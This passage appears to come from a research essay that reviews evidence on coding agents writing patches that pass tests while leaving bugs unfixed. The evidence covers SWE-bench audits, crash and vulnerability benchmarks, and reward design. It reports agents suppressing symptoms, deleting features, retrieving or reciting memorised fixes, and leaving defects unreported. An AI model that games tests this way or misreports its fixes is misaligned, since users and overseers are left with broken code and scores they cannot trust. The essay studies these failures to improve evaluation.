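The argument applies better to failures of large, well-defended systems than to many ordinary bugs. In the calculator that adds instead of subtracting, one wrong sign and an ordinary input are enough to give a wrong answer. Programmers can also rerun a failure with one thing changed, which accident investigators usually can't do. Cook himself warns that patching the last step before a failure does little to prevent further accidents and usually makes the system more complex, which adds places for new faults.

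### When a downstream guard is right

Still, a check far from the origin of a bad value is sometimes the best fix. If the date program is given a file that contains 31 February, no change to the program can correct the file, so the program has to reject the date. Rejecting it in the error handler is a proper response to untrusted input.

Programmers also find faults in code they can't change. In *An empirical study on downstream workarounds for cross-project bugs*, Ding, Ma and colleagues describe working around a fault in another project's code as common practice, although that project's developers should fix it. Zeller observes that if those developers insist their library is fine and its users are calling it wrongly, the location of the error depends on whom you ask.

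Sometimes a programmer could change the faulty code but has good reason not to. *The Design Space of Bug Fixes and How Developers Navigate It*, by Murphy-Hill, Zimmermann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 40 Microsoft engineers and a survey of more than 300. One engineer's program displayed disk sizes that were far too large because its lowest layer reported kilobytes where the display expected megabytes. He converted the number in a higher layer because Microsoft discourages changes to that kind of interface. In the survey, 89% said that avoiding changes to external interfaces usually or always influenced their choice of fix.

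The choice of fix also depends on timing. The engineers made more cautious changes as a release approached, and a guard can stop a crash in a running service while somebody looks for the cause. But temporary fixes tend to stay in place. Among the Microsoft respondents, 44% said that bugs with a suboptimal first fix rarely or never got the best one later, and 14% said they usually or always did. An agent that adds an emergency guard should therefore report that the defect remains, although the test reward gives it no incentive to do so.

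Murphy-Hill and colleagues first assumed that most fixes were either root-cause fixes or workarounds, but they found the distinction less and less clear as they went on. The engineers' median estimate was that 52% of their bugs had more than one possible fix.

### Why some patches are still wrong

Even when a bug has several possible causes, some patches that end the failure are better than others. Böhme and colleagues counted a patch as correct, wherever it changed the code, if it introduced no new errors and left no other test that would fail because of the same bug. Several different patches for `find` met this standard, but one that restored the pointer only after a minus sign did not, because `find -mtime +2` still gave the wrong files.

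The same standard works for the shop. Suppose an agent catches the error in the checkout and sets the price to 0. This stops the crash, but new customers pay nothing, which is wrong under any reading of the documentation. All three repairs pass a test that a new customer pays the full price, but this patch fails it. If the agent instead adds a None check only to the checkout, the patch fails a second test, which covers the new customer's invoice. Someone who considers the invoice crash a separate bug will presumably still want invoices to work.

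Diallo and colleagues' idea of correctness on more inputs can also be used to compare patches without naming a root cause. By that measure, the defensive patch for PHP's range() is no more correct than the original code, because the call still doesn't return the list it should.

These tests depend on knowing the intended behaviour, as the sceptics say. If find_discount returns 0, the page that offers a first discount stops working, and only somebody who knows about that page will test it. But evidence of intent is often nearby. *PROBE* (2026) compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix. Its rules for judging bug reports exclude inputs that a project doesn't claim to handle and, normally, complaints about only the wording or type of an error. But if a similar function handles the same case cleanly, the rules count the inconsistency as a real bug. In the shop,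 a related function that returns 0 for missing customers would be a reason for find_discount to do the same.

### What follows for rewards based on one patch

This view most undermines rewards that compare an agent's edit with the reference patch. Suppose the shop's maintainers made find_discount return 0. Four attempts all repair the crash correctly, two in find_discount and two in the files that call it. If the reward is 1 for editing the same file as the maintainers and 0 otherwise, the attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training then discourages the two correct repairs in the calling files as strongly as if they had failed.

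Scoring by line makes such mistakes more likely, because successful patches differ in their lines far more often than in their files. *From Finding to Fixing* also reports that 20% to 29% of reference patches only add lines, so no existing line can be the right answer. Coarser scoring leads to fewer of these mistakes, but it gives the two PHP patches the same score.

The reference patch may itself be a workaround. One engineer whom Murphy-Hill and colleagues interviewed dealt with an occasional error by having the program resubmit the job, which usually worked. He never found out why the error occurred, because he had ten other bugs to fix. If a training set included his change, a location reward would favour an agent that copied the workaround over one that found the cause.

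DBGBench suggests that rewards should rely less on the reference patch and more on the diagnosis. Programmers largely agreed on why a program failed, so a reward could compare an agent's explanation with theirs. Tests could check whether the agent's edit fixes variants of the failure and preserves behaviour that should stay the same. But collecting such diagnoses by hand is slow. The 12 participants spent 29 working days diagnosing and patching 27 bugs.

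## How often patches that pass SWE-bench tests are wrong

Researchers met this problem before language models could write code. GenProg, one of the best-known early repair programs, made random edits to a faulty program and looked for a version that passed every test. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined its patches and those of two related programs, RSRepair and AE. They ran the tests again and studied every patch that passed:

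| Program | Patches examined | Passed the tests | Correct | Passed by removing functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Most of the patches had been counted as passing tests that they actually failed, because the original checks were weak. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error and did not check the image.

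The patches that passed mostly amounted to deleting code or returning early from a function. In one libtiff bug, a safety check rejected input that it should have accepted. The repair programs removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code. No test included input that the check should have rejected.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a program that can only remove functionality, to show how weak the tests were. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the 105 bugs, three of them correct, while GenProg found passing patches for 18. When the researchers added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches, it produced 13 more, all wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. Better tests stopped the wrong patches but didn't lead GenProg to correct ones, possibly because it couldn't write the code that a correct repair needed.

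These rates don't carry over to SWE-bench, where agents write far more varied code and never see the official tests. But the habit of equating passing with correct has survived. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), papers from software engineering typically separate correct patches from those that merely pass, while papers aimed at AI researchers report only the pass rate. Several groups have now audited patches for ordinary issues. (Crashes and security holes need their own audits, because benchmarks usually grade them differently.)

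### Adding tests to SWE-bench

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. They ran these tests on the reference patch and on agents' passing patches from the public leaderboard. When the results differed, two of the researchers read the patches and tests to decide whether the official tests had a gap.

One gap in the tests involved a function in Seaborn, a charting library, that fits a curve to data points and needed to handle missing values. The maintainers' patch drops any point that lacks either coordinate. An agent's patch drops missing x values and missing y values separately, then raises an error if the two lists have different lengths. It passes the official test, which removes both coordinates of the same points, so the lists have equal length, but it fails the new test, which removes only an x value.

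The agent's patch can also go wrong without an error. Suppose the third of five points lacks its x value and the fourth lacks its y value:

| | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 | Point 4 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | missing | 4 | 5 |
| y | 1 | 4 | 9 | missing | 25 |

The shortened lists are 1, 2, 4, 5 and 1, 4, 9, 25. They have the same length, so the function would fit its curve through (4, 9), a point that isn't in the data.

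Yu and colleagues found gaps in the tests for 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in SWE-bench Lite. On those tasks, 92 of 584 passing patches in Verified were wrong (15.7%), as were 170 of 599 in Lite (28.4%). These rates cover only tasks with a known gap, so they are not error rates for either benchmark as a whole.

The researchers also found that the grading program misread some test results, for instance when a test's name and its result were on different lines of the log. Fixing this exposed 79 wrong patches in Verified and 64 in Lite, some of which the new tests had also caught. In total, they found 169 wrong patches in Verified and 176 in Lite.

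With the added tests, the score of Amazon's agent, the leader on Verified, fell only slightly, from 55.0% to 53.6%. The tests showed that seven of its 275 passing patches (2.5%) were wrong. The true number may be higher, because the added tests can miss mistakes too.

### Comparing patches with the maintainers' fix

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) came closer to an overall rate by examining all 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the maintainers changed along with their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's test files, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference patch passed.

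They then built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for inputs on which an agent's patch and the reference patch behave differently. It traces which functions lead to the changed code and asks a language model for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. It runs each test 20 times with each patch to remove unreliable tests. PatchDiff found a difference for 260 patches, or 29.6%.

A difference doesn't make a patch wrong, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand:

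| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: broke something that had worked | 11 |
| Wrong: fixed only part of the issue | 6 |
| Wrong: made an unrelated change that altered behaviour | 3 |
| Wrong: contained a plain coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Undecided | 51 |

In this sample, 22 patches (28.6%) were certainly wrong. Wang and colleagues applied that share to all 260 patches and added 23 that had failed the wider test run but that PatchDiff had not flagged. By this estimate, about 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the agents' scores by roughly six percentage points.

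The estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable. If all of them were wrong, the figure would be about 31%. In one undecided case, the plotting library Matplotlib could not save a figure because the figure contained a drawing surface that Python can't store. The agent's patch leaves the surface out, so a reloaded figure has none, while the maintainers' patch keeps it available after loading. Leaving it out is common practice, and the issue doesn't specify what should happen, so the auditors could not judge the patch without knowing what the maintainers intended.

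### Passing the agent's own tests

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) instead measured how often patches that pass tests generated from the issue fail the official tests. They combined patches from Agentless with tests from a separate test generator on 449 issues. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated test, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the official tests. With GPT-4o, 176 passed the generated test and 58 of them (33.0%) failed the official tests.

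When a patch failed the generated test, the model could revise either one, for up to 15 rounds. This produced 22 more Claude patches that passed the generated test, but 14 of them failed the official tests. The net gain was five resolved issues, because some other issues had already been resolved or got worse.

In one example, Django's administration pages displayed JSON, a common data format, in Python's notation. The agent's revised patch converts the value to JSON and, if the conversion fails, displays the placeholder for an empty field. The generated test used only a valid value. The official test also includes an invalid value, which the page should display unchanged, but the patch would show administrators an empty field instead.

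These percentages show how little an agent can conclude from passing a generated test. They don't measure how often wrong patches pass SWE-bench's tests, because all of these patches failed them. Ahmed and colleagues did not determine how often a weak generated test was at fault and how often the patch was.

### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the official tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 reference patches, which the projects had merged. They were not told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

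The maintainers accepted 68% of the reference patches. METR therefore treats 68% as the ceiling and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so an acceptance rate of 34% becomes an adjusted score of 50%. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the models' SWE-bench scores, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

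For each rejection, the maintainer gave a main reason:

- *Core functionality*: the patch doesn't resolve the issue, or the solution has bugs.
- *Breaks other code*: the patch damages something else in the project.
- *Code quality*: the patch is wordy, for instance, or ignores the project's conventions.

A rejected patch may therefore still work. Claude Opus 4 improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly by producing patches with only quality problems where the earlier model's patches failed the tests, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than Anthropic's models. But objections to style probably don't explain the whole gap. METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the reference patches reached roughly that level, and the models' scores were still about half their test scores.

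METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after review. METR also expects that better prompting would remove many of the problems. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a new patch, and they may have recognised some of the old fixes. The study covers three of the benchmark's twelve projects, and the newest model it tested is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

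### How many of the errors are symptom patches

None of these audits of SWE-bench counts symptom patches. Yu and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues report only totals, and the other two sort errors by their effect:

| Kind of error | Wang and colleagues | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete fix | 6 of 22 wrong patches | Under "core functionality" |
| Wrong new behaviour | 5 of 22 | Mostly under "core functionality" |
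| Damage to other features | 11 of 22 | "Breaks other code" |
| Poor style | Outside the study | "Code quality" |
| Symptom patch | No category | No category |

A symptom patch can end up in several of these rows. For example, SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but a user found that it also rejected the ordinary point (1, 2) when automatic evaluation was off. The check takes the imaginary part of each coordinate and rejects the point if Python treats any result as true, which it does for every number except 0. With evaluation off, the imaginary part of 1 stays an unevaluated expression instead of becoming 0, and Python treats that expression as true too.

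The maintainers changed the check so that it rejects a point only if an imaginary part is definitely not zero. The agent's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off. This removes the reported error but leaves the faulty comparison in place, and SymPy now accepts points it should reject. This is a symptom patch under the working definition. Wang and colleagues write that the patch failed to locate and fix the bug correctly, but classify it as breaking a working feature.

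The study's numbers allow a rough upper estimate of how many passing patches are symptom patches. If all 17 sampled patches that broke a feature or fixed only part of the issue were symptom patches, there would be about 57 among the 260 patches that behaved differently. Adding the 23 that only the wider test run caught gives 80 of 877 passing patches, or 9%. Counting only patches known to be wrong, the true share must be lower, since many regressions are simple accidents. Including the undecided patches could raise it.

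Two older studies come closer to counting patches that treat only the symptom. Qi and colleagues give figures for patches that removed functionality, although removing code is occasionally the right repair, as Kali's three correct patches show. In DBGBench, about 7% of the programmers' patches treated only the symptom. The SWE-bench audits don't show whether agents do better or worse than that.

### What agents do before a wrong patch

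Some habits of coding agents could lead to symptom patches. Ceka, Pujar and colleagues (2025) compared Agentless's patches for 192 resolved issues with the maintainers' fixes in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents Through the Lens of Traceability*. They found that 28% of the patches matched the fixes except in layout and comments, while 14% shared no recognisable structure with them. In the 12 pairs they read from this second group, the agents tended to add a condition or move a function call, usually at a single spot. The maintainers more often reorganised the code or changed it in several places.

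The defensive patch for PHP adds a condition at the point of failure. But all of these patches had passed, and Ceka and colleagues didn't test whether any left the defect in place. They found that, at every level of difficulty, agents succeed less often on issues with two to five fail-to-pass tests than on issues with one. They take this as a sign that additional tests catch wrong patches that would otherwise pass. Issues with more tests may also require a patch to do more.

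*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) has the clearest evidence that agents write symptom patches. It analyses 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified. Fifty-five of the 500 tasks were not solved by any agent, although 12 of these needed a change of at most ten lines in one file. The paper compares the best agent's patch for each of the 12 with the reference patch. The agent found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in ten, but every patch failed.

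One of the 12 involves Matplotlib on high-resolution screens. The library doubles a figure's resolution for display and stores the original value separately. Matplotlib saved figures with the doubled value, so a figure's resolution doubled again each time it was saved and reloaded, from 200 to 400 to 800. The maintainers added three lines that restore the original value before saving. The agent identified the doubling but tried to prevent it by editing four files in the display code.

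Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the 12 failures to poor judgement about where to intervene, and describe them as patching symptoms rather than root causes. That description fits some of the ten better than others. In four, the agent changed the code that uses a wrong value instead of the code that produces it, or made a similar mistake. In another, they say the agent followed the fix proposed in the issue, while the maintainers chose a redesign.

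The official tests rejected all of these patches, so the cases show that agents write symptom patches and that SWE-bench catches some of them, but not how many pass. Since the researchers selected tasks that every agent had failed, the ten cases also don't establish how common symptom patches are among failed patches in general.

The same study looked at what agents do in their first ten steps. Agents that waited longer before their first edit resolved more issues, with a rank correlation of 0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1. Agents that spent more of those steps editing resolved fewer (−0.78). Agents that spent more time testing also tended to resolve more (0.50), but one resolved 78% of the issues with almost no testing. Stronger models may have better habits, and "resolved" here means only that the patch passed the tests, so the correlations don't prove that reading first prevents bad patches.

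### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

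Most of these flaws make the tests reject correct patches, which is the opposite of the error discussed so far. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require implementation details that the issue doesn't specify. In another 18.8%, they check features that the issue never mentions. For example, one SymPy task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

The second problem is that models have seen some of the answers. The projects are public, and every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the issue for some tasks. One Django task requires an option called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of Django had introduced this option. A model that remembers the maintainers' fix can submit a root-cause fix without diagnosing the bug,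 so audits on these tasks may underestimate how often agents write symptom patches in unfamiliar code.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after finding flaws there too, and asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers. The Decoder reports that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were flawed, and that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version history. The research group Epoch AI still publishes results for the older benchmark, but its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels that benchmark "Flawed".

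High scores on SWE-bench Verified are therefore weak evidence of skill at fixing bugs. The benchmark is more useful for comparing two versions of one model that differ only in their training, as in many of the reward experiments, because the same flawed tests grade both versions and both start with the same memorized material. Even then, a training method that produced more symptom patches would not lower the score as long as those patches passed the tests.

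### An audit that could settle the share

A direct count would need issues filed after the models' training data ends and a random sample of passing patches from current agents. Examining only patches that behave differently from the reference patch, as PatchDiff does, saves work but misses symptom patches when the tool finds no input that exposes the difference.

Programmers would diagnose each bug and write down variants of the failure before seeing any agent's patch. They would include inputs that the program should still refuse. For the SymPy bug, one is a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off. Two reviewers would then run the variants on each patch and judge separately whether the defect remains. A patch that leaves the defect untouched and fails a variant would count as a symptom patch. One that corrects the faulty code in one place but misses another would count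 as an incomplete fix. The reviewers would record a patch as undecided if the documentation and the maintainers can't settle what the program should do.

If around 5% of passing patches leave the defect in place, checking about 460 patches, each for a different issue, would be enough to estimate that share to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. Mixing in the maintainers' own patches without labels would show how often people leave the defect in place on the same bugs.

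## How often crash and security fixes only silence the failure

Symptom patches are easier to recognise when the issue is a crash than when it describes some vague misbehaviour. A crash happens at a known line, and one added check can prevent it without changing the code that produced the bad value. Researchers can look for other inputs that reach the same defect and see whether the program still crashes or gives a wrong answer. The rates of symptom patching for crashes may not carry over to ordinary bugs, because a crash report shows where a check would work.

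### Three generations of models on 112 bugs

Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs from 84 open-source projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. They included a bug only if the maintainers had added or changed a test along with their fix. Each patch goes through four checks:

1. *Build*: the project still compiles.
2. *Proof-of-concept input*: ten runs with the known input produce no crash related to the bug.
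3. *Existing tests*: the tests from before the fix still pass.
4. *Developer's tests*: the maintainers' new tests pass too.

The defensive patch for PHP's range() passes the first three and fails the fourth. To see how common such patches are, the researchers ran three Claude models in the same open-source harness. The agents got a description of each bug and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the proof-of-concept input or the developer's tests.

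| Model | Stops the crash | Passes existing tests | Passes developer's tests | Crash-stopping patches that fail developer's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 38 of 87 (43.7%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 41 of 95 (43.2%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 33 of 101 (32.7%) |

A third of the newest model's crash-stopping patches fail the maintainers' tests. A benchmark that checked only for the crash would miss these failures and make the task look nearly solved. Le and colleagues conclude that models are getting better at suppressing symptoms but only marginally better at passing the maintainers' tests.

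That describes the first step in the table better than the second. From Sonnet 4.0 to Sonnet 4.5, crash-stopping rose by 7 points and developer's-test passes by 4. From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.7, crash-stopping rose by 5 points and developer's-test passes by 12.5. Over both steps combined, passes on the developer's test, the stricter measure, rose more. But each model had only one run, and with about 100 crash-stopping patches per model, the fall from 43% to 33% could be due to chance.

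Two other experiments kept the model fixed at Sonnet 4.0 and changed the information it received. On the 62 Go bugs, the agent stopped 59 crashes instead of 43 when it could read the proof-of-concept input, a short program that triggers the failure. But it passed the developer's tests for only 30 bugs, up from 26. On the 25 C and C++ bugs, instructions for building and testing the project raised the number of crashes stopped from 18 to 23, and the number of bugs that passed the developer's tests from 7 to 9. In both experiments, most of the additional patches that stopped a crash did not pass the developer's tests.

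A pass on the developer's tests doesn't prove that the agent diagnosed the bug either. In a separate run with web search on, an agent fetched the maintainers' fix within its first four tool calls, followed it, and passed. Another agent found an earlier version of the fix in the project's history and reproduced it almost line for line. The standard setup turns off web search and removes the history, but a model may still have memorized a fix from its training data.

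### What a failed developer's test means

A patch can also repair the defect and still fail a developer's test, because maintainers can use these tests to enforce the project's specifications and conventions too. When two designs are both reasonable, the test may accept only the one the maintainers chose. Le and colleagues acknowledge that some of the tests may be "overly narrow", and they treat a pass as evidence of agreement with the maintainers, not as proof of correctness. The 33 failures they report for Opus 4.7 are therefore not a count of symptom patches.

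CVE-Bench, a benchmark of 20 vulnerabilities described in *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026), gives some idea of how much faulty tests can lower scores. Claude Sonnet wrote its tests from the security advisory, the old code and the fix, because many of the maintainers' fixes came without tests. Every test failed on the old code and passed on the fixed code, but five rejected valid alternative fixes. Correcting those five raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points. An error of that size in Le and colleagues' tests would narrow the 29.5-point gap for Opus 4.7 but would not close it.

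To count symptom patches, somebody has to read the patches. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) did this for 630 of them. The team, from Georgia Tech, ran ten combinations of agent and model on 63 crashes from a competition held by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The competition used vulnerabilities written for the purpose, so the models could not have memorised the fixes. Of the 630 patches, 145 compiled, passed the existing tests and stopped the crash, but were wrong:

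| Problem | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| Treated the symptom | 38 |
| Addressed the right defect with too weak a check | 28 |
| Used the wrong function or data type | 15 |
| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

Some patches appear in more than one row. The second row includes agents that enlarged a buffer, a fixed block of memory, so that data no longer ran past its end, without correcting the size calculation, which was off by one.

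Team Atlanta reports that 20% to 40% of the patches that passed automated checks were wrong, depending on the agent. The 145 wrong patches must have come from roughly 360 to 630 passing ones, so about 6% to 10% of passing patches treated only the symptom. The rate of wrong patches is falling. On the same crashes, about 38% of the passing patches from Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet were wrong in 2025, compared with about 20% for the best combinations of agent and model in early 2026.

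### Crashes whose cause lies elsewhere

An agent can sometimes find the defect by reading the stack trace. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies crashes where this doesn't work. It starts with SEC-bench, an earlier benchmark of 300 vulnerabilities in C and C++ projects, which checks only whether the known input still causes a crash. OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of SEC-bench's tasks.

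This score looks less impressive given where Codex made its edits. In 92 of the tasks, the maintainers fixed the bug outside the functions in the stack trace. In 64% of those tasks, Codex changed a function in the trace and still passed.

One of the vulnerabilities is in mruby, a compact version of Ruby. Its compiler translates the user's program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine carries out. If a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a single array. In one kind of assignment, two of the 15 places are already taken, so packing has to start at 13 ordinary arguments, but a condition in the compiler compares the number with 14. The virtual machine then receives 15 loose arguments and treats the first one as the address of an array. It reads memory it shouldn't, and the program crashes.

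The maintainers corrected the condition in the compiler. An agent instead made the virtual machine check that the first argument is an array before reading it. This stops the reported crash, which involved replacing part of a string, but replacing part of an array still crashes because other code reads the arguments in that case. If the first argument happens to be an array, it passes the new check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as though it were the full list of arguments. The program then continues with the wrong values and no error.

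Shen and colleagues built PatchBench from 213 vulnerabilities whose fixes all lie outside the stack trace. They moved each vulnerability into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code so that a memorized fix would no longer work. They also prepared every reference patch by hand and discarded tasks where the original fix had missed the cause. The share of Codex's patches that closely resembled the maintainers' fixes fell from 22% on SEC-bench to almost zero on PatchBench.

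The new checks rely on *fuzzing*, which means running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. For each task, ten minutes of fuzzing stay close to the original crash and another ten explore the program more widely. This produces two sets of inputs:

- *Variants* crash the vulnerable program but not the one with the reference patch. An agent's patch fails if any of them still causes a crash.
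- *Harmless inputs* crash neither program. A patch fails if one of them now causes a crash, or if the output differs from the output with the reference patch.

The patch must also pass the project's own tests wherever the reference patch does. The table gives results for five of the eleven agents, and the third and fourth columns show how many patches passed each part of the checks on its own:

| Agent | Stops the known crash | Stops all variants | Behaves correctly otherwise | Passes everything |
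|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

Codex stops the known crash about as often as it did on SEC-bench, so the harder tasks alone don't explain its lower score. The checks also change the ranking, since GPT-5 stops far more crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but solves slightly fewer tasks. A larger budget hardly helped Codex, whose score rose only to 61.5% when its limit went from $5 to $25 per task.

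Of the 207 Codex patches that stopped the known crash, 81 failed another check. Shen and colleagues found that 41 of these, about a fifth of the 207, added incomplete checks to the code near the crash. Other patches stopped every crash but left wrong values in the program, deleted the feature that crashed, or rejected valid input. Buttercup, a system from the DARPA competition, stopped an overflow in the network analyser nDPI by deleting the code that extracts details of encrypted connections.

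The reference patch can introduce a difference incidentally, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes, and most of the differences in Wang and colleagues' audit remained undecided. Differences were more informative for the Codex vulnerability patches. Shen and colleagues read all 18 that failed only the output comparison, and none had properly fixed the vulnerability.

PatchBench selects for bugs where careful searching helps, so 59.2% probably understates how well Codex repairs ordinary crashes. But the benchmark's checks can also overstate success, since a manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check left part of the root cause unfixed.

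### Early returns and substituted values in Linux

Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*, describe what symptom patches look like in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. They assembled 534 crashes that an automated fuzzing service had reported since April 2024. Among patches that stopped the crash without matching the maintainers' fix, they identify three common types. Suppose an earlier miscalculation gives a function a length of −1:

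- *Early return*: the function exits when it sees −1, so the crash never happens, but neither does the function's work.
- *Silently substituted value*: the patch changes −1 to a valid length such as 0 and carries on, where the function should have reported an error.
- *Incoherent fix*: the patch deals with the length but leaves related values or the error handling inconsistent with it.

Huang and colleagues don't report how often each type occurs, and their totals give only a wide range for the number of symptom patches. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped 74.2% of the crashes, and for 19.9% of the bugs its patch both stopped the crash and was judged equivalent to the maintainers' fix by a language model. An equivalent patch must have the same structure and logic as that fix, so a valid patch written differently doesn't count. The share of valid patches therefore lies between the two figures.

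Gemini 3 Pro stopped 58.1% of the crashes when it could not test its patches, and 75.0% when it could run the patched kernel and check whether the crash was gone. But the share of patches equivalent to the maintainers' fix rose only from 15.0% to 15.3%. Huang and colleagues attribute some of the additional successes to patches that suppress the crash without fixing its cause. Others could be correct repairs in another form, but the Go bugs showed a similar pattern even under a less rigid standard, with the pass rate on developers' tests also improving much less than the rate of stopping crashes.

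### Six difficult vulnerabilities

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, uses a stricter definition of success, under which a patch must close every known way to exploit the vulnerability and make no erroneous change to the program's behaviour. The researchers work for 1Password, which sells a password manager and other security products. They chose six serious vulnerabilities that became public between March and May 2026, too recently for the models to have learned the fixes. Each real fix also had to be complicated, with changes to several files, functions or code paths.

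GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 6,480 patches for these six vulnerabilities. The prompts varied, and some gave the model wrong information about the cause or the fix. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) summarises the results, after the removal of 400 attempts in which the model had looked for the real fix:

| Result | Share of patches |
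|---|---|
| Closed the vulnerability without other harm | 26.0% |
| Closed it but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left it open, added a new vulnerability, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean fixes was 31% when the prompt contained only correct information, and 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the fix. More than a third of the patches in the first two rows were also fragile, because they blocked a route to the dangerous code instead of making the code safe. For example, in Spring AI, a Java framework, user text could reach a component that runs it as code. The models often neutralised certain characters in the text, whereas a proper fix replaces the component with a restricted one, so it no longer matters which characters get through.

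Six bugs are a small sample, even with many patches for each, and the rates varied considerably from bug to bug. The grading is another weakness. Mierczuk and colleagues had the two models grade their own patches and each other's. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, points out that, by the paper's own account, these grades matched human review only 65.9% of the time. The post also describes an error in the answer key, which came from the Linux maintainers' first fix. The models reproduced the error in 248 patches, and the graders noticed it in 24 of them.

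1Password has a commercial interest in these results, which its research page displays beside advertisements for its security products, under the message that AI-written patches still need expert review. That interest is a reason to want an independent replication, and the company has released the patches and its software so that others can attempt one. However, the Linux grading error made the models look better than they were, which would be surprising if the company had exaggerated the problem.

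### What each check detects and costs

| Check | What it adds | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known crash input | Detects patches that don't stop the crash | Symptom patches that do | One run of the program, or about 20 minutes for a Linux kernel |
| Existing tests | Detects damage to features that have tests | Most symptom patches | Running the test suite |
| Fuzzed variants | Detects guards that cover only one route to the crash | Patches that replace every crash with a wrong result | About 20 minutes of fuzzing per bug |
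| Comparison of outputs | Detects wrong results on harmless inputs | Behaviour that the inputs don't reach | A reference patch that somebody has verified |
| Developer's tests | Detect departures from the maintainers' intent | Anything the maintainers didn't test | Little, if the tests exist |
| Expert review | Can establish whether the defect remains | Mistakes by the reviewer | Skilled labour for every patch |

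The first two checks hardly separate a repair from a symptom patch, yet Le and colleagues found that three security-fix benchmarks (SEC-bench, ARVO and ExtractFix) rely on the crash input alone. In *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Pogorelec (2026) advises buyers of repair tools to ask whether the vendor's score includes the maintainers' tests.

Fuzzed variants of the crashing input are the easiest check that can tell many symptom patches from real fixes, because the same inputs can test every later patch for that bug. They would catch the mruby guard that protects only one route to the crash, but not PHP's defensive patch, which leaves no input that crashes. Catching that patch requires knowing the right output, from a developer's test or a trusted reference patch.

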